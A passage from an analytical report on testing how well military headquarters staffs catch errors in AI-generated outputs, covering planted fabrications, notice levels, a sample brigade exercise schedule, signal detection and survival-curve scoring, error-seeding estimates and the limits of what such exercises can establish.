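Planting errors makes them more common, which could itself improve the staff's checking. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary task, 10 per cent of 250 displays contained a T. For some students, the researchers scattered another 50 displays with a T among the ordinary ones, raising the share to 25 per cent, and told the students after each whether they had been right. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Other students did better after a block of 50 extra displays, half with a T, in the middle of the task.

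Later experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from people believing that targets were common, and that it depended on how closely the extra targets resembled the real ones. If officers respond the same way, planting wrong dates would make them better at finding wrong dates but might do little to help them find faulty inferences. The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Becker and colleagues saw no increase, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment helped people find rare ones but produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets was no better for detection than having two people screen.

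None of these experiments used staff documents, where it is harder to say how rare an error is. If one statement in 100 is false and each output contains 20 statements, about 18 per cent of outputs will contain at least one error. Errors would then seem common to an officer who thinks about whole documents but rare to one who checks each sentence.

### When is suspicion worth the time?

The error rate affects how often officers are right when they flag an output, even if they check equally well at every rate. Suppose they detect 60 per cent of false outputs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are false, they catch 120 and raise 40 false alarms, so 75 per cent of their flags are right. If 10 are false, they catch six and raise about 50 false alarms, so about 11 per cent of their flags are right.

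If resolving each flag takes ten minutes, the first staff spends about 13 minutes for every error it finds, and the second about an hour and a half. A section head in the second headquarters might reasonably tell officers to raise fewer doubts, even though they check exactly as well as officers in the first. An exercise with many fabrications can therefore lead officers to overestimate how useful checking is with a reliable model.

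A high rate of planted errors can make the staff suspicious of the exercise. If they read 120 outputs in two days, a rate of 20 per cent would give them 24 false ones, and they would probably soon guess that the errors were planted. A rate of 1 per cent would give them only about one. A rate near 10 per cent, or 12 false outputs, is a workable compromise, though no experiment has shown at what rate officers begin to notice.

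### No notice, general notice or full notice

Designers also have to decide what to tell the staff beforehand. With no notice, officers know that they will use an AI tool in an exercise but not that anyone will plant errors in its outputs. With general notice, they know that control may add errors, but not when, where or how many. With full notice, they know that the documents in front of them contain planted errors. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares these levels of notice in a military staff, so designers have to infer their effects from other work.

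Giving the staff no notice of the planted errors comes closest to ordinary work, but it is unlikely to work twice with the same people. The staff may not stay unaware through even a single exercise. If an officer finds an obvious fabrication and tells colleagues that the tool is unreliable, they have been warned even though exercise control told them nothing. Evaluators should therefore compare the errors caught before and after the first widely shared discovery.

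Telling staff that errors will be planted, but not when, is more sustainable. Airport screeners know that the software sometimes adds fake weapons to their images, but still miss some. Hunter and colleagues suggest keeping the timing of a reliance drill unpredictable while encouraging users to report any mistakes they find. Telling staff in advance also makes it easier to get their consent to the deception.

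Warning officers about errors in the AI outputs may affect their checking less than one might expect. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants that targets would be rare and told them not to answer "no" automatically, but the group that couldn't correct its answers still missed 31 per cent of the rarest targets. They had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped somewhat. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, encountering extra targets changed how well people searched. The errors officers find during the exercise may therefore influence them more than a warning in instructions they read two weeks earlier.

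Telling the staff in advance that the outputs contain planted errors turns the exercise into a search for errors, as in the Marine Corps' Red Pen Review, so the detection rate measures what the staff can find when they are looking. Control should not tell them how many errors were planted, because they might stop after finding the last one and miss an unplanted error further down the page.

General notice followed by a short session with full notice works well for most exercises. If officers miss most fabrications during normal work but find similar ones when told to look, they have the knowledge and documents they need but aren't checking. If they miss them in both cases, the problem is more likely to be the training, the available evidence or the fabrications themselves.

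### A two-day schedule for a brigade staff

The staff in this example belongs to a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers. It has about 60 officers and specialists in three cells (intelligence, operations and logistics), working in day and night shifts. Two weeks before the exercise, everyone learns from the exercise instructions that the AI tool can make mistakes and that control may add some.

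The designers prepare 12 pairs of outputs. Each cell has four pairs, one for each combination of shift and deadline (15 minutes or two hours). The designers write a clean and a false version of every output and test the false versions on officers from another unit. They then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the first or second output will be false. One person keeps the coin-toss results and loads the outputs into the gateway.

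| Time | Staff | Exercise control |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 0700–1000 | Day shift sets up and reads the mission | Sends only clean outputs; observers start in every cell |
| 1000–1500 | Day shift plans a river crossing | Sends the first output of each of the six day-shift pairs |
| 1500–1900 | Day shift briefs the commander and hands over | Sends only clean outputs; notes any false statements in the briefing |
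| 1900–2400 | Night shift writes the orders | Sends the first output of each of the six night-shift pairs |
| Day 2, 0000–0600 | Night shift revises the orders after an enemy attack | Sends the second output of each night-shift pair |
| 0600–0800 | Night shift hands over | Sends only clean outputs; observers note which doubts the night shift passes on |
| 0800–1300 | Day shift runs the crossing | Sends the second output of each day-shift pair |
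| 1300–1400 | Each cell examines four new outputs with full notice | Plants errors in two of the four |
| 1400–1600 | Everyone attends the debrief | Reveals the answer key and explains how each error could have been caught |

By 1300 on the second day, the staff have received about 120 outputs. The 12 pairs supply 24 of these, half of them false. Another 36 are prepared clean outputs, and about 60 are the model's answers to questions the officers came up with themselves. Specialists check those 60 answers afterwards for unplanted errors. If the answers contain none, and the staff detect 60 per cent of false outputs and flag 5 per cent of correct ones, they will catch about seven false outputs and raise about five false alarms.

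For its short-deadline pair, the logistics cell's day shift receives two ammunition summaries, one each day, and the coin toss selects the second to be false. The first summary correctly gives the artillery 600 shells. The second says that a convoy brought another 400, but the delivery note in the shared folder lists 140. The cell has 15 minutes before the artillery's fire plan is due. An officer who opens the note can tell the artillery to plan for fewer shells. If nobody does, the artillery will probably plan to fire shells it doesn't have. The log will record whether anyone opened the note.

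An hour after the deadline, control has the artillery send a routine report with the correct count, so that one false number doesn't distort the rest of the battle. If an officer first notices the discrepancy then, the evaluators record the late catch separately, because the fire plan has already gone out.

The schedule sets short deadlines for six fabrications and long ones for another six. If the staff catch three of the six with short deadlines and five of the six with long ones, the difference could be due to time pressure or chance. To find out, control would need to run the same script with several more brigades, replacing any fabrications that officers have told others about.

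## How are detection and its speed scored?

Evaluators have to define what counts as a catch, because the same staff might score 85 per cent by one definition and 30 per cent by another. They also need to count the true statements that the staff flags as wrong, since officers who object to everything will catch every fabrication. Speed is hard to score because most staffs will never catch some of the fabrications. If evaluators leave those out, a staff can seem faster because it caught fewer.

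### The steps of a catch

Suppose a model's summary gives a bridge's load limit as 70 tonnes, but the engineer survey gives 40. A complete catch takes five steps:

1. An officer doubts the figure.
2. The officer checks it against the survey.
3. The officer reports the error to the section that issued the summary.
4. That section corrects the summary and tells everyone who received it.
5. The commander chooses a route without relying on the false figure.

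Here are invented results for a staff that received 20 planted fabrications:

| Step | Fabrications that reached it | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted | 17 | 85% |
| Checked | 15 | 75% |
| Reported | 8 | 40% |
| Corrected | 7 | 35% |
| Kept out of the decision | 6 | 30% |

At this headquarters, officers looked up 15 false statements but reported only eight, so teaching them to spot errors would not help much. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in their framework for human oversight of AI, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that people who notice a problem also need the authority, skill and willingness to act on it. For example, a logistics captain may think that correcting the intelligence section's summary is somebody else's job.

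The report is the most practical step to use for the main detection rate, because doubts are often invisible and the last two steps depend on other people. But the commander cares most about the last step, so evaluators should publish the whole table. If the commander never needed the bridge, evaluators should leave its false figure out of the count for the last step, because the error had no chance to do harm.

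Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest a similar test for civilian systems under the EU's AI Act. Evaluators would record whether people monitoring a system for a set time detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. The alternative is a checklist with items such as whether the system has a stop button. A headquarters also relies on a checklist if it only confirms that an officer signed each draft.

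### Silent corrections, lucky rejections and wrong reasons

Officers often skip steps, so evaluators should record a yes or no for each one, not just the last step the staff reached.

An officer might change 70 to 40 in the draft order and tell nobody. The order is now right, but other sections still have the summary with the wrong figure. Evaluators can credit the officer with doubting the figure, checking it and partly correcting it, but not with reporting it. They need some evidence that the officer noticed the error, such as a log entry showing that the officer opened the survey, because someone could also have copied the right figure from last week's order without ever reading the wrong one.

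Another officer might distrust all AI text, discard the summary unread and work from the original reports. The false figure stays out of the decision, but nobody has detected it. Evaluators should credit only the last step, keeping the error out of the decision. If an officer finds one of five fabrications and then discards the summary, evaluators should record one catch. The other four count as neither catches nor misses, because the officer had a good reason to stop reading.

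Officers can also flag a planted error for the wrong reason. For example, someone might question the 70-tonne limit because they wrongly believe an air strike damaged the bridge. If this leads them to call the engineers, they will probably learn the true limit, and the catch is as good as any other. If they only write "bridge damaged?" in the margin, they haven't found the error. Evaluators can publish a strict detection rate that requires the right reason and a lenient one that does not.

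Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a strict count of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, such as a low price. A reviewer that rejected everything would have caught every planted error, and under some conditions one model rejected more than 95 per cent of the sound recommendations. The researchers therefore checked whether each correct rejection named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. About 98 per cent did, so the models had found the errors.

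### Telling false statements from true ones

A detection rate depends on both how well people can tell false statements from true ones and how readily they flag a statement. Signal detection theory separates the two, and it applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of stimuli apart (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

The calculation starts from the hit rate (H), which is the share of planted fabrications that the staff flag, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of clean statements that they flag.

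The theory assumes that every statement causes some doubt. False statements cause more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some true statements look odd and some false ones look ordinary. An officer flags any statement that causes doubt above a threshold. If the officer lowers the threshold, both hits and false alarms increase.

Two numbers describe this:

- Sensitivity, d' = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the average doubt that false and true statements cause. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart.
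- Bias, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, is the position of the threshold. Zero is neutral, a negative number means that the officer flags readily, and a positive one means that the officer is reluctant to flag.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, 80 per cent gives about 0.84, and 5 per cent gives about −1.64.

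Consider two staffs that each receive 20 planted fabrications and 100 clean statements:

| | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Clean statements flagged | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.524 | −1.645 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| Bias, c | −0.16 | 0.70 |

A catches more fabrications, but B is better at telling them from true statements. A's hit rate is higher because it flags more statements of both kinds. If B became suspicious enough to flag 30 of the 100 clean statements, the theory predicts it would catch about 92 per cent of the fabrications, compared with A's 80 per cent.

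Judging by the two numbers, the staffs need different remedies. A needs to get better at distinguishing good statements from bad ones, perhaps through training or easier access to sources. B may only need to hear that the commander would rather have more false alarms than missed fabrications. With only 20 fabrications, though, the difference in d' between these staffs could easily be due to chance.

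If a staff catches all 20 fabrications, z(H) is infinite, so evaluators need a correction before they can calculate d'. *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, gives a conventional one that treats 20 out of 20 as 19 out of 20. Chen and colleagues instead added a half to the number of flags and one to the number of statements. For a staff that also flags 5 of 100 clean statements, these methods give a d' of about 3.3 and 3.6 respectively, so evaluators should choose one before seeing the results.

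The designers also need to decide whether to count false alarms by statement or by document. If 100 clean statements come from ten summaries, five false alarms in five different summaries would mean that the staff wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the statements but half of the summaries. Specialists should recheck every "clean" statement that the staff flagged, because it may contain an unplanted error that the designers missed.

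Studies differ even on what the sign of c means. In the table above, the staff that tends to reject AI outputs has a negative c. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people decide whether to take an AI's advice, instead gives a negative c to people who tend to accept it.

### How the theory applies to people overseeing AI

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that oversight can reduce the risks of AI only if people reliably detect its errors. It defines sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both. The argument is theoretical, and the sensitivity and response bias of a military staff remain unknown.

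Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, such as biased hiring recommendations. People disagree about what is fair, so researchers have to choose a standard before they can count hits and false alarms. False claims about the enemy's intentions raise the same problem, so the answer key should explain why the available evidence rules each one out.

An accuracy score can miss a change in how much evidence people need before they report something. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the public to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold, measured by c, was between 0.19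 and 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. People who could explore the evidence with AI, but received no recommendation, had roughly the same threshold as people without AI.

A hit in this experiment meant detecting a theme, not an error by the AI, so the result doesn't show that officers who read AI drafts become more reluctant to flag errors. Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are as susceptible as novices may not apply to officers either, because their participants were lay people, and having more knowledge relevant to a word puzzle is very different from having commanded an artillery battery.

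Chen and colleagues varied how thoroughly a recommending system claimed to have checked its own work, and found that this changed the bias of the models judging its recommendations. The models could always see the review that exposed each planted error, and they caught at least 99 per cent of the errors whatever the system claimed. However, they rejected 39 per cent of sound recommendations when the system made no claim about checking and 60 per cent when it described its checks in detail. Their accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent, while d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Anyone who saw only the accuracy might have concluded that the models had become worse at finding errors.

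The researchers also sorted the false alarms by reason. In about 60 per cent of them, the reason given was that the review didn't make clear which restaurant it described. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, this objection disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. Language models did the checking in this study, and officers may react differently to a detailed account. But a headquarters could sort its own false alarms in the same way. If officers keep flagging true statements because they can't trace them to a report, better references might help more than training.

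### Time to detection

Suppose a staff receives ten fabrications. It catches five of them, after 10, 25, 40, 90 and 200 minutes, and never catches the other five.

The staff caught five of the ten fabrications, taking an average of 73 minutes. This average excludes the fabrications it missed, so a staff that catches fewer can appear faster. If this staff had also missed the last two it caught, its average would have dropped to 25 minutes. The median over all ten fabrications is 200 minutes, which is how long the staff took to catch half of them. If it had caught only four, the median could not be calculated.

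If the commander has to decide after 60 minutes, the staff has caught only three of the ten fabrications in time. The number caught before the decision is usually the most useful measure, and evaluators can calculate it even when a staff misses most of the fabrications. If the fabrications affect different decisions, evaluators can compare the time of each catch with the deadline for the decision it affects.

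A curve of the share of fabrications still uncaught over time shows more than any of these numbers. It starts at 100 per cent and drops with every catch. In this example it falls to 70 per cent after 40 minutes and levels off at 50 per cent after 200 minutes. The commander can read off the share at any deadline.

The curve is harder to draw when evaluators can't watch every fabrication for the same length of time. One may reach the staff half an hour before the exercise ends, and exercise control may withdraw another after an hour. Statisticians call these cases censored if the staff hadn't caught the fabrication by then, because they might have caught it later. Counting them as permanent misses understates the staff's detection rate, and leaving them out discards the fact that they went uncaught for 30 or 60 minutes.

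The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, handles this by counting each fabrication only while it is still in play. At each catch, evaluators multiply the curve's previous height by the share of fabrications then in play that remained uncaught. The table compares the original example with one in which two of the five uncaught fabrications leave play, one after 30 minutes and the other after 60.

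| Time of catch | Uncaught, if all ten stay in play | In play just before the catch, if two leave | Uncaught, if two leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 9 | 80% |
| 40 minutes | 70% | 7 | 69% |
| 90 minutes | 60% | 5 | 55% |
| 200 minutes | 50% | 4 | 41% |

At 40 minutes, for example, the staff catches one of the seven fabrications it could still catch, so the estimated share uncaught falls from 80 per cent to about 69 per cent (six-sevenths of 80).

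The method assumes that the staff would have caught the two withdrawn fabrications at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable if control fixes the withdrawal times in advance. But if control withdraws a false statement because the staff is about to act on it, probably nobody had begun to doubt it, and the curve will overstate the staff's performance. Evaluators should also draw separate curves for outputs with short and long deadlines, because officers may check them at different speeds.

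Scorers also need to decide when the clock starts. If a false summary arrives at 0600 and an officer opens it at 0655 and flags it at 0705, the headquarters has taken 65 minutes and the officer ten. The commander is exposed to the error for the full 65 minutes, so that is the time to detection. The officer's ten minutes help explain the delay, since they show that the summary sat unopened for 55 minutes and faster reading would hardly have helped.

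### One officer's score and the staff's

A staff can catch a much larger share of errors than its average member does. If four officers read the same ten fabrications and each catches two or three that the others miss, together they could catch all ten, even though the average officer caught only 25 per cent. If they all catch the same five, the staff's score and the officers' average are both 50 per cent. Evaluators should therefore calculate both the staff's score and the officers' average, and record who caught what.

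Even if an officer's score counts only fabrications in outputs they opened, it can be unfair to those who read a document after others have corrected it. Suppose analysts catch 14 of 20 fabrications and correct them before the section head sees the draft. The head then catches two of the remaining six, or 33 per cent, compared with the analysts' 70 per cent. But those six were probably the hardest to spot, so the head may be the better checker. To compare the two, evaluators have to give them the same outputs separately.

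Each extra reviewer may catch fewer of the remaining errors than commanders hope, because readers tend to find the same errors difficult. If three readers each caught 60 per cent of fabrications independently, together they would catch about 94 per cent. If each instead caught 90 per cent of the easy half and 30 per cent of the hard half, they would still average 60 per cent, but together they would catch only about 83 per cent.

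That calculation assumes that the readers don't influence each other, but a second reader who sees the first one's initials on the draft may check less carefully. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, either of whom could leave the responsibility to the other. They worked through the roles on paper and did not measure the effect. The reviewers of a draft have also all read the same false sentence before forming their own views, so three signatures on it are weaker evidence than agreement among three officers who each worked out the answer from the reports.

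*Beyond AI advice* compares taking an AI's advice with a method in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person decides if they disagree. If the people are right 70 per cent of the time, the AI 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, the method gives the right answer about 83 per cent of the time. A staff could use it for a narrow question, such as which bridge can carry a tank, but not once everyone has read the model's draft.

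Different reviewers can still catch more errors together than alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up across reviewers. If three independent readers each flag 5 per cent of true statements, together they flag about 14 per cent.

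Counting each officer who misses the same fabrication as a separate test of the staff would overstate how precisely the exercise measures the staff's detection rate.

### What checking costs

If each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, staff A spends seven hours and 40 minutes on its 46 flags, and staff B spends two hours and 50 minutes on its 17. A's four extra catches took nearly five more hours of work, or a little over an hour each.

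With a reliable model, each extra error caught would take far more time. If only ten of 1,000 statements were false, A would spend about 42 more hours than B to catch two more errors, nearly all of them on false alarms. That may be worth the time if one of the errors would have sent aircraft to board the wrong ship, but not if both are misspelt place names.

The best threshold therefore depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models a person and a machine identifying military targets, uses the standard calculation. For a staff, the threshold is the number of true statements per false one, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a miss. If 1 per cent of statements are false and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false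 alarm, the threshold is 1, which is neutral. If a miss does only ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 10. Officers should then flag a statement only if what they notice about it is at least about ten times as likely in a false statement as in a true one.

Chen and colleagues calculate from their results that, in a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the more detailed accounts would prevent seven misses but cause 105 additional false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

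Acting on a false alarm can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

Evaluators should record delays separately from staff hours. Three officers who each spend 20 minutes checking a fire plan use one staff hour and may hold up the artillery for 20 minutes. One officer who spends an hour checking a summary that nobody needs until morning uses the same staff time but delays nothing. For each product, evaluators can compare when it was due with when it went out, and ask whether checking caused the difference. They should include checks that found nothing wrong, since these take time even though they leave no flag.

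Taking more time doesn't always make decisions more accurate. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who received a simple recommendation took 28.9 seconds and were about as accurate.

There seem to be no published figures for the staff hours a headquarters spends checking AI outputs. An exercise could measure them, preferably along with the time a similar staff needs to write the same documents without AI. If a model saves the intelligence cell three hours of drafting a summary, but the cell spends four hours checking it, the cell loses an hour, though the summary may still be better than the one its officers would have written.

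## What can the results establish?

The detection rate for planted errors shows how many of the model's own errors a staff would miss only if both kinds are equally easy to catch, and designers can rarely show that they are. Without that evidence, if officers catch 60 per cent of planted fabrications, it does not follow that they miss 40 per cent of unplanted errors. An exercise gives better support to narrower claims, such as that a certain staff can miss a certain error, or that one way of checking works better than another.

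### Error seeding

Software engineers have known this calculation since the 1970s as error seeding. *Software Quality* credits it to Harlan Mills, who described it in a 1972 technical report at IBM. One member of a test team puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. The team then assumes that it has found the same share of the real faults as of the planted ones. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has tags. For a staff exercise, the formula is:

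> total unplanted errors = unplanted errors caught × fabrications planted ÷ fabrications caught

McConnell (1997) gives an example with an imaginary program. Engineers plant 50 errors, and testers find 31 of them along with 600 unplanted errors. The program therefore started with about 967 unplanted errors, of which about 367 remain.

Suppose a staff catches 12 of 20 planted fabrications, or 60 per cent, and also catches nine errors that the model made by itself during the same exercise. If the staff caught unplanted errors at the same rate, there were 15 of them and it missed six. But if unplanted errors were only half as likely to be caught, there were 30 and the staff missed 21.

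The exercise produces the same counts in both cases, so evaluators can't tell from them whether six or 21 errors got through. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, course notes from Simon Fraser University, states that the discovery rate for planted faults represents the whole test only if those faults are representative of real ones. Planted errors may be far from representative. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested on image captions found planted errors about seven times as often as real ones. If a headquarters staff showed the same gap, there would be about 100 unplanted errors, and the staff would have missed more than 90 of them.

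The estimate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose that the 20 planted errors were ten wrong numbers, of which the staff caught nine, and ten omissions, of which it caught three. If the staff also caught three unplanted wrong numbers and six unplanted omissions, calculating each kind separately gives a total of about three unplanted wrong numbers and 20 unplanted omissions. The staff would have missed about 14 unplanted errors, more than twice as many as the combined calculation gives. McConnell recommends planting errors across all of a program's functions and at every level of severity, from crashes to cosmetic flaws. A headquarters would therefore plant every kind of error that the model makes and include errors in every section's documents.

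The formula is also useless when a staff catches no unplanted errors, because it then gives a total of zero however many the staff missed. A staff that catches 60 per cent of errors would miss three out of three about 6 per cent of the time, so the outputs could easily have contained two unplanted errors, or even three.

Evaluators can check the assumption by asking specialists to review the model's unscripted answers after the exercise. If the specialists find 12 errors and the staff had caught four of them, the staff's detection rate for these errors was 33 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the fabrications. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the true gap is probably larger, because the staff are likely to have missed any errors that the specialists missed. A good audit also directly counts the errors that got through, so evaluators don't need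 the formula for those outputs.

### How much 20 fabrications can tell

A staff that catches 12 of 20 fabrications has a detection rate of 60 per cent on the day, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run rate on similar fabrications runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. With those two rates, the error-seeding formula gives between 12 and 23 unplanted errors, so the staff may have missed between three and 14. The full range is wider, because chance also affects how many of the unplanted errors a staff catches. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. These limits account only for chance and don't correct for fabrications that are easier to catch than the model's own errors.

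The interval from 39 to 78 per cent also assumes that the 20 results are independent. They usually aren't, because a staff with a careful chief or a good engineer tends to catch several fabrications, and a tired or badly organised one tends to miss several. The correlation between results from the same staff measures this dependence. At zero, a staff that caught one fabrication is no more likely than any other staff to have caught another. Planting more than one fabrication per staff adds no information if the correlation is one, because each staff then catches either all of them or none.

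To calculate the equivalent number of independent observations, evaluators divide the total number of fabrications by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number given to each staff and r is the correlation between results from the same staff. Four staffs with five fabrications each and a correlation of 0.3 give 20 ÷ 2.2, or about nine independent observations. The table shows the results for other ways of distributing the same 20 fabrications.

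| Design | Independent observations the results are worth |
|---|---|
| One staff receives all 20 | 3 |
| Four staffs receive five each | 9 |
| Ten staffs receive two each | 15 |
| Twenty staffs receive one each | 20 |

With nine observations instead of 20, the confidence interval around 60 per cent widens to roughly 30 to 84 per cent. Planting more fabrications in the same staff hardly helps. Even 100 in one headquarters would provide only about as much information as three independent observations, because they would all reflect the habits of one group of people. Designers who want to learn about staffs in general should therefore recruit more staffs. A commander who cares only about one headquarters can make fuller use of its 20 results, although some may still depend on each other, for example because the same alert officer was on duty for six of them.

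The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and no published figure for military staffs seems to exist. Evaluators can estimate the correlation from their own results, but an estimate from four staffs is very rough.

Results can also depend on each other because several staffs receive the same fabrications. If four staffs get the same five fabrications and one fabrication is clumsy, all four staffs will probably catch it. The exercise then has 20 results but only five fabrications to represent everything the model might get wrong.

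Even a perfect score leaves considerable doubt about how often a staff misses fabrications. A staff that misses 14 per cent in the long run would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in 20, so a score of 20 out of 20 rules out only miss rates above about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent, a staff would have to catch 59 in a row, and to rule out one above 1 per cent, 299. Planting 299 fabrications in a single exercise would turn it into a search for errors.

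### Claims from best to worst supported

One recorded miss in an exercise is enough to prove beyond much doubt that a particular error can get past a particular staff. Suppose the logistics cell in the two-day example reads the false ammunition summary and passes its figure to the artillery without checking the delivery note. Evaluators need a log showing that someone read the summary, and confirmation that the cell could have opened the note in time. The miss doesn't show how often this happens, but it may be enough reason to have someone compare ammunition figures with delivery notes. A single catch proves much less, since the same cell might miss the same error on another night.

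To show that one way of checking works better than another, designers have to assign the procedures at random and test them on equally difficult fabrications. As with the airport X-rays, even clumsy fabrications can show which procedure is better, as long as they don't favour one of them. A checklist that requires officers to verify every number will look excellent if the designers planted mostly wrong numbers, but it may not help officers catch a bad inference about the enemy.

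Comparing two procedures takes more staffs than most armed forces would want to use. To have a four in five chance of detecting an improvement in the detection rate from 60 to 80 per cent, designers need about 80 independent results for each procedure. With five fabrications per staff and a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same staff, they need about 36 staffs for each procedure. If every staff instead uses both procedures, on different fabrications that the designers assign at random, differences in skill between staffs largely cancel out. About 12 staffs could then be enough, each receiving five fabrications under each procedure. This works only if using one procedure doesn't affect how staffs perform under the other. For example, officers who use a checklist in the morning may remember it in the afternoon, when they are supposed to work without one.

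It is harder to show that a staff meets a standard, such as catching 80 per cent of the model's false statements. The result then depends on the exact detection rate, so a staff that should fail could pass because the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones or the officers are more alert than usual. The designers need to set the standard beforehand, run the exercise under normal working conditions, and have evidence that the planted errors match the model's own in kind and difficulty.

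An exercise gives the least support to the claim that a model is safe to use because people review its outputs, though this is probably the claim commanders most want to make. Safety depends on how often the model makes errors and how much harm they do, as well as on how many the staff catch. Suppose a headquarters reads 400 outputs a week, one in 200 contains a false statement, and one in ten of those statements could get somebody killed. That makes about ten dangerous statements a year. A staff that catches 80 per cent of them will miss two, and one that catches 60 per cent will miss four. The exercise measures only the detection rate. Evaluators have to get the other figures from audits of the model and from people who know the operations, and somebody in authority has to decide whether missing two a year is acceptable.

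The detection rate for dangerous errors may differ from the average. It may be higher if officers check dangerous statements more carefully, or lower if the most damaging errors fit what everyone already believes. A fair judgement also needs a comparison with a staff that works without the model, because officers make mistakes when they write their own summaries.

### The argument between the score and the claim

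To show that a system is fit for use, engineers often write an assurance case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement of what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence collected under test conditions supports a claim about the system in real use.

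After a planted-error exercise, evaluators might claim that a brigade staff will keep at least 80 per cent of the model's false statements out of its orders, because it kept out 18 of 20 planted ones. To support this claim, they have to argue that the planted errors were as hard to catch as the model's own, that the staff worked as it normally does, and that neither the model nor the people will change much. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the count of 18 is still correct but no longer supports the claim, so writing them out shows a commander what to question.

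Richard and colleagues focus mainly on agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, which fall into four groups. Testers assume that they can specify what a system does, that it stays stable, that tests of its parts provide evidence about the whole, and that people can supervise it. The researchers look for ways to recover the first three groups of assumptions but don't assess whether current methods can show that supervision works.

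Richard and colleagues give two reasons for leaving supervision out. Supervision depends on both the operator and the system, so testing it requires experiments on people, which their collection of practices doesn't include. They also think testers have to measure the system's own performance before they can judge whether people rely on it too much. An officer who approves nearly every draft may be right to do so if the model is nearly always correct. The second reason seems less of an obstacle for a planted-error exercise, because the designers know each fabrication is false and can tell that accepting it was a mistake without knowing the model's overall accuracy. They do need to know that accuracy to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

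According to the paper, supervising operators need a usable idea of what the system is doing and where it is likely to fail, the authority and time to intervene, and a manageable number of things to watch. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails. They conclude that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough to show that oversight is effective. People who supervise software agents seem to check selectively because they can't inspect everything.

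In one of the paper's scenarios, a system continually reassigns tasks between units and officers approve the changes. An approval rate that rises to 98 per cent could mean that the system has become more reliable or that approval has become routine. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject recommendations and why. Planted fabrications could also help to separate the two explanations. If officers approve 98 per cent of sound outputs and 95 per cent of false ones, approval has become routine, but if they approve only 20 per cent of the false ones, they are still checking.

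The paper also recommends a form of error seeding for groups of AI agents that pass work to each other. Testers put known faults into the messages between agents, then record how far each fault travels and whether anything stops it. An error can seem more credible each time another agent repeats it. Staff exercise designers could use the same method to follow one false statement from an agent's intelligence summary, through a second agent's plan, to the order that an officer signs. The result would show whether anything checked the statement before it reached the officer.

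Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the problems from how agentic systems work and from descriptions of test methods, and did not demonstrate them in operational tests. They also exclude models that answer a single question and retain nothing, which include many of the drafting tools staffs use today. Evidence about those tools still has to be connected to a claim.

### What defence test guidance asks

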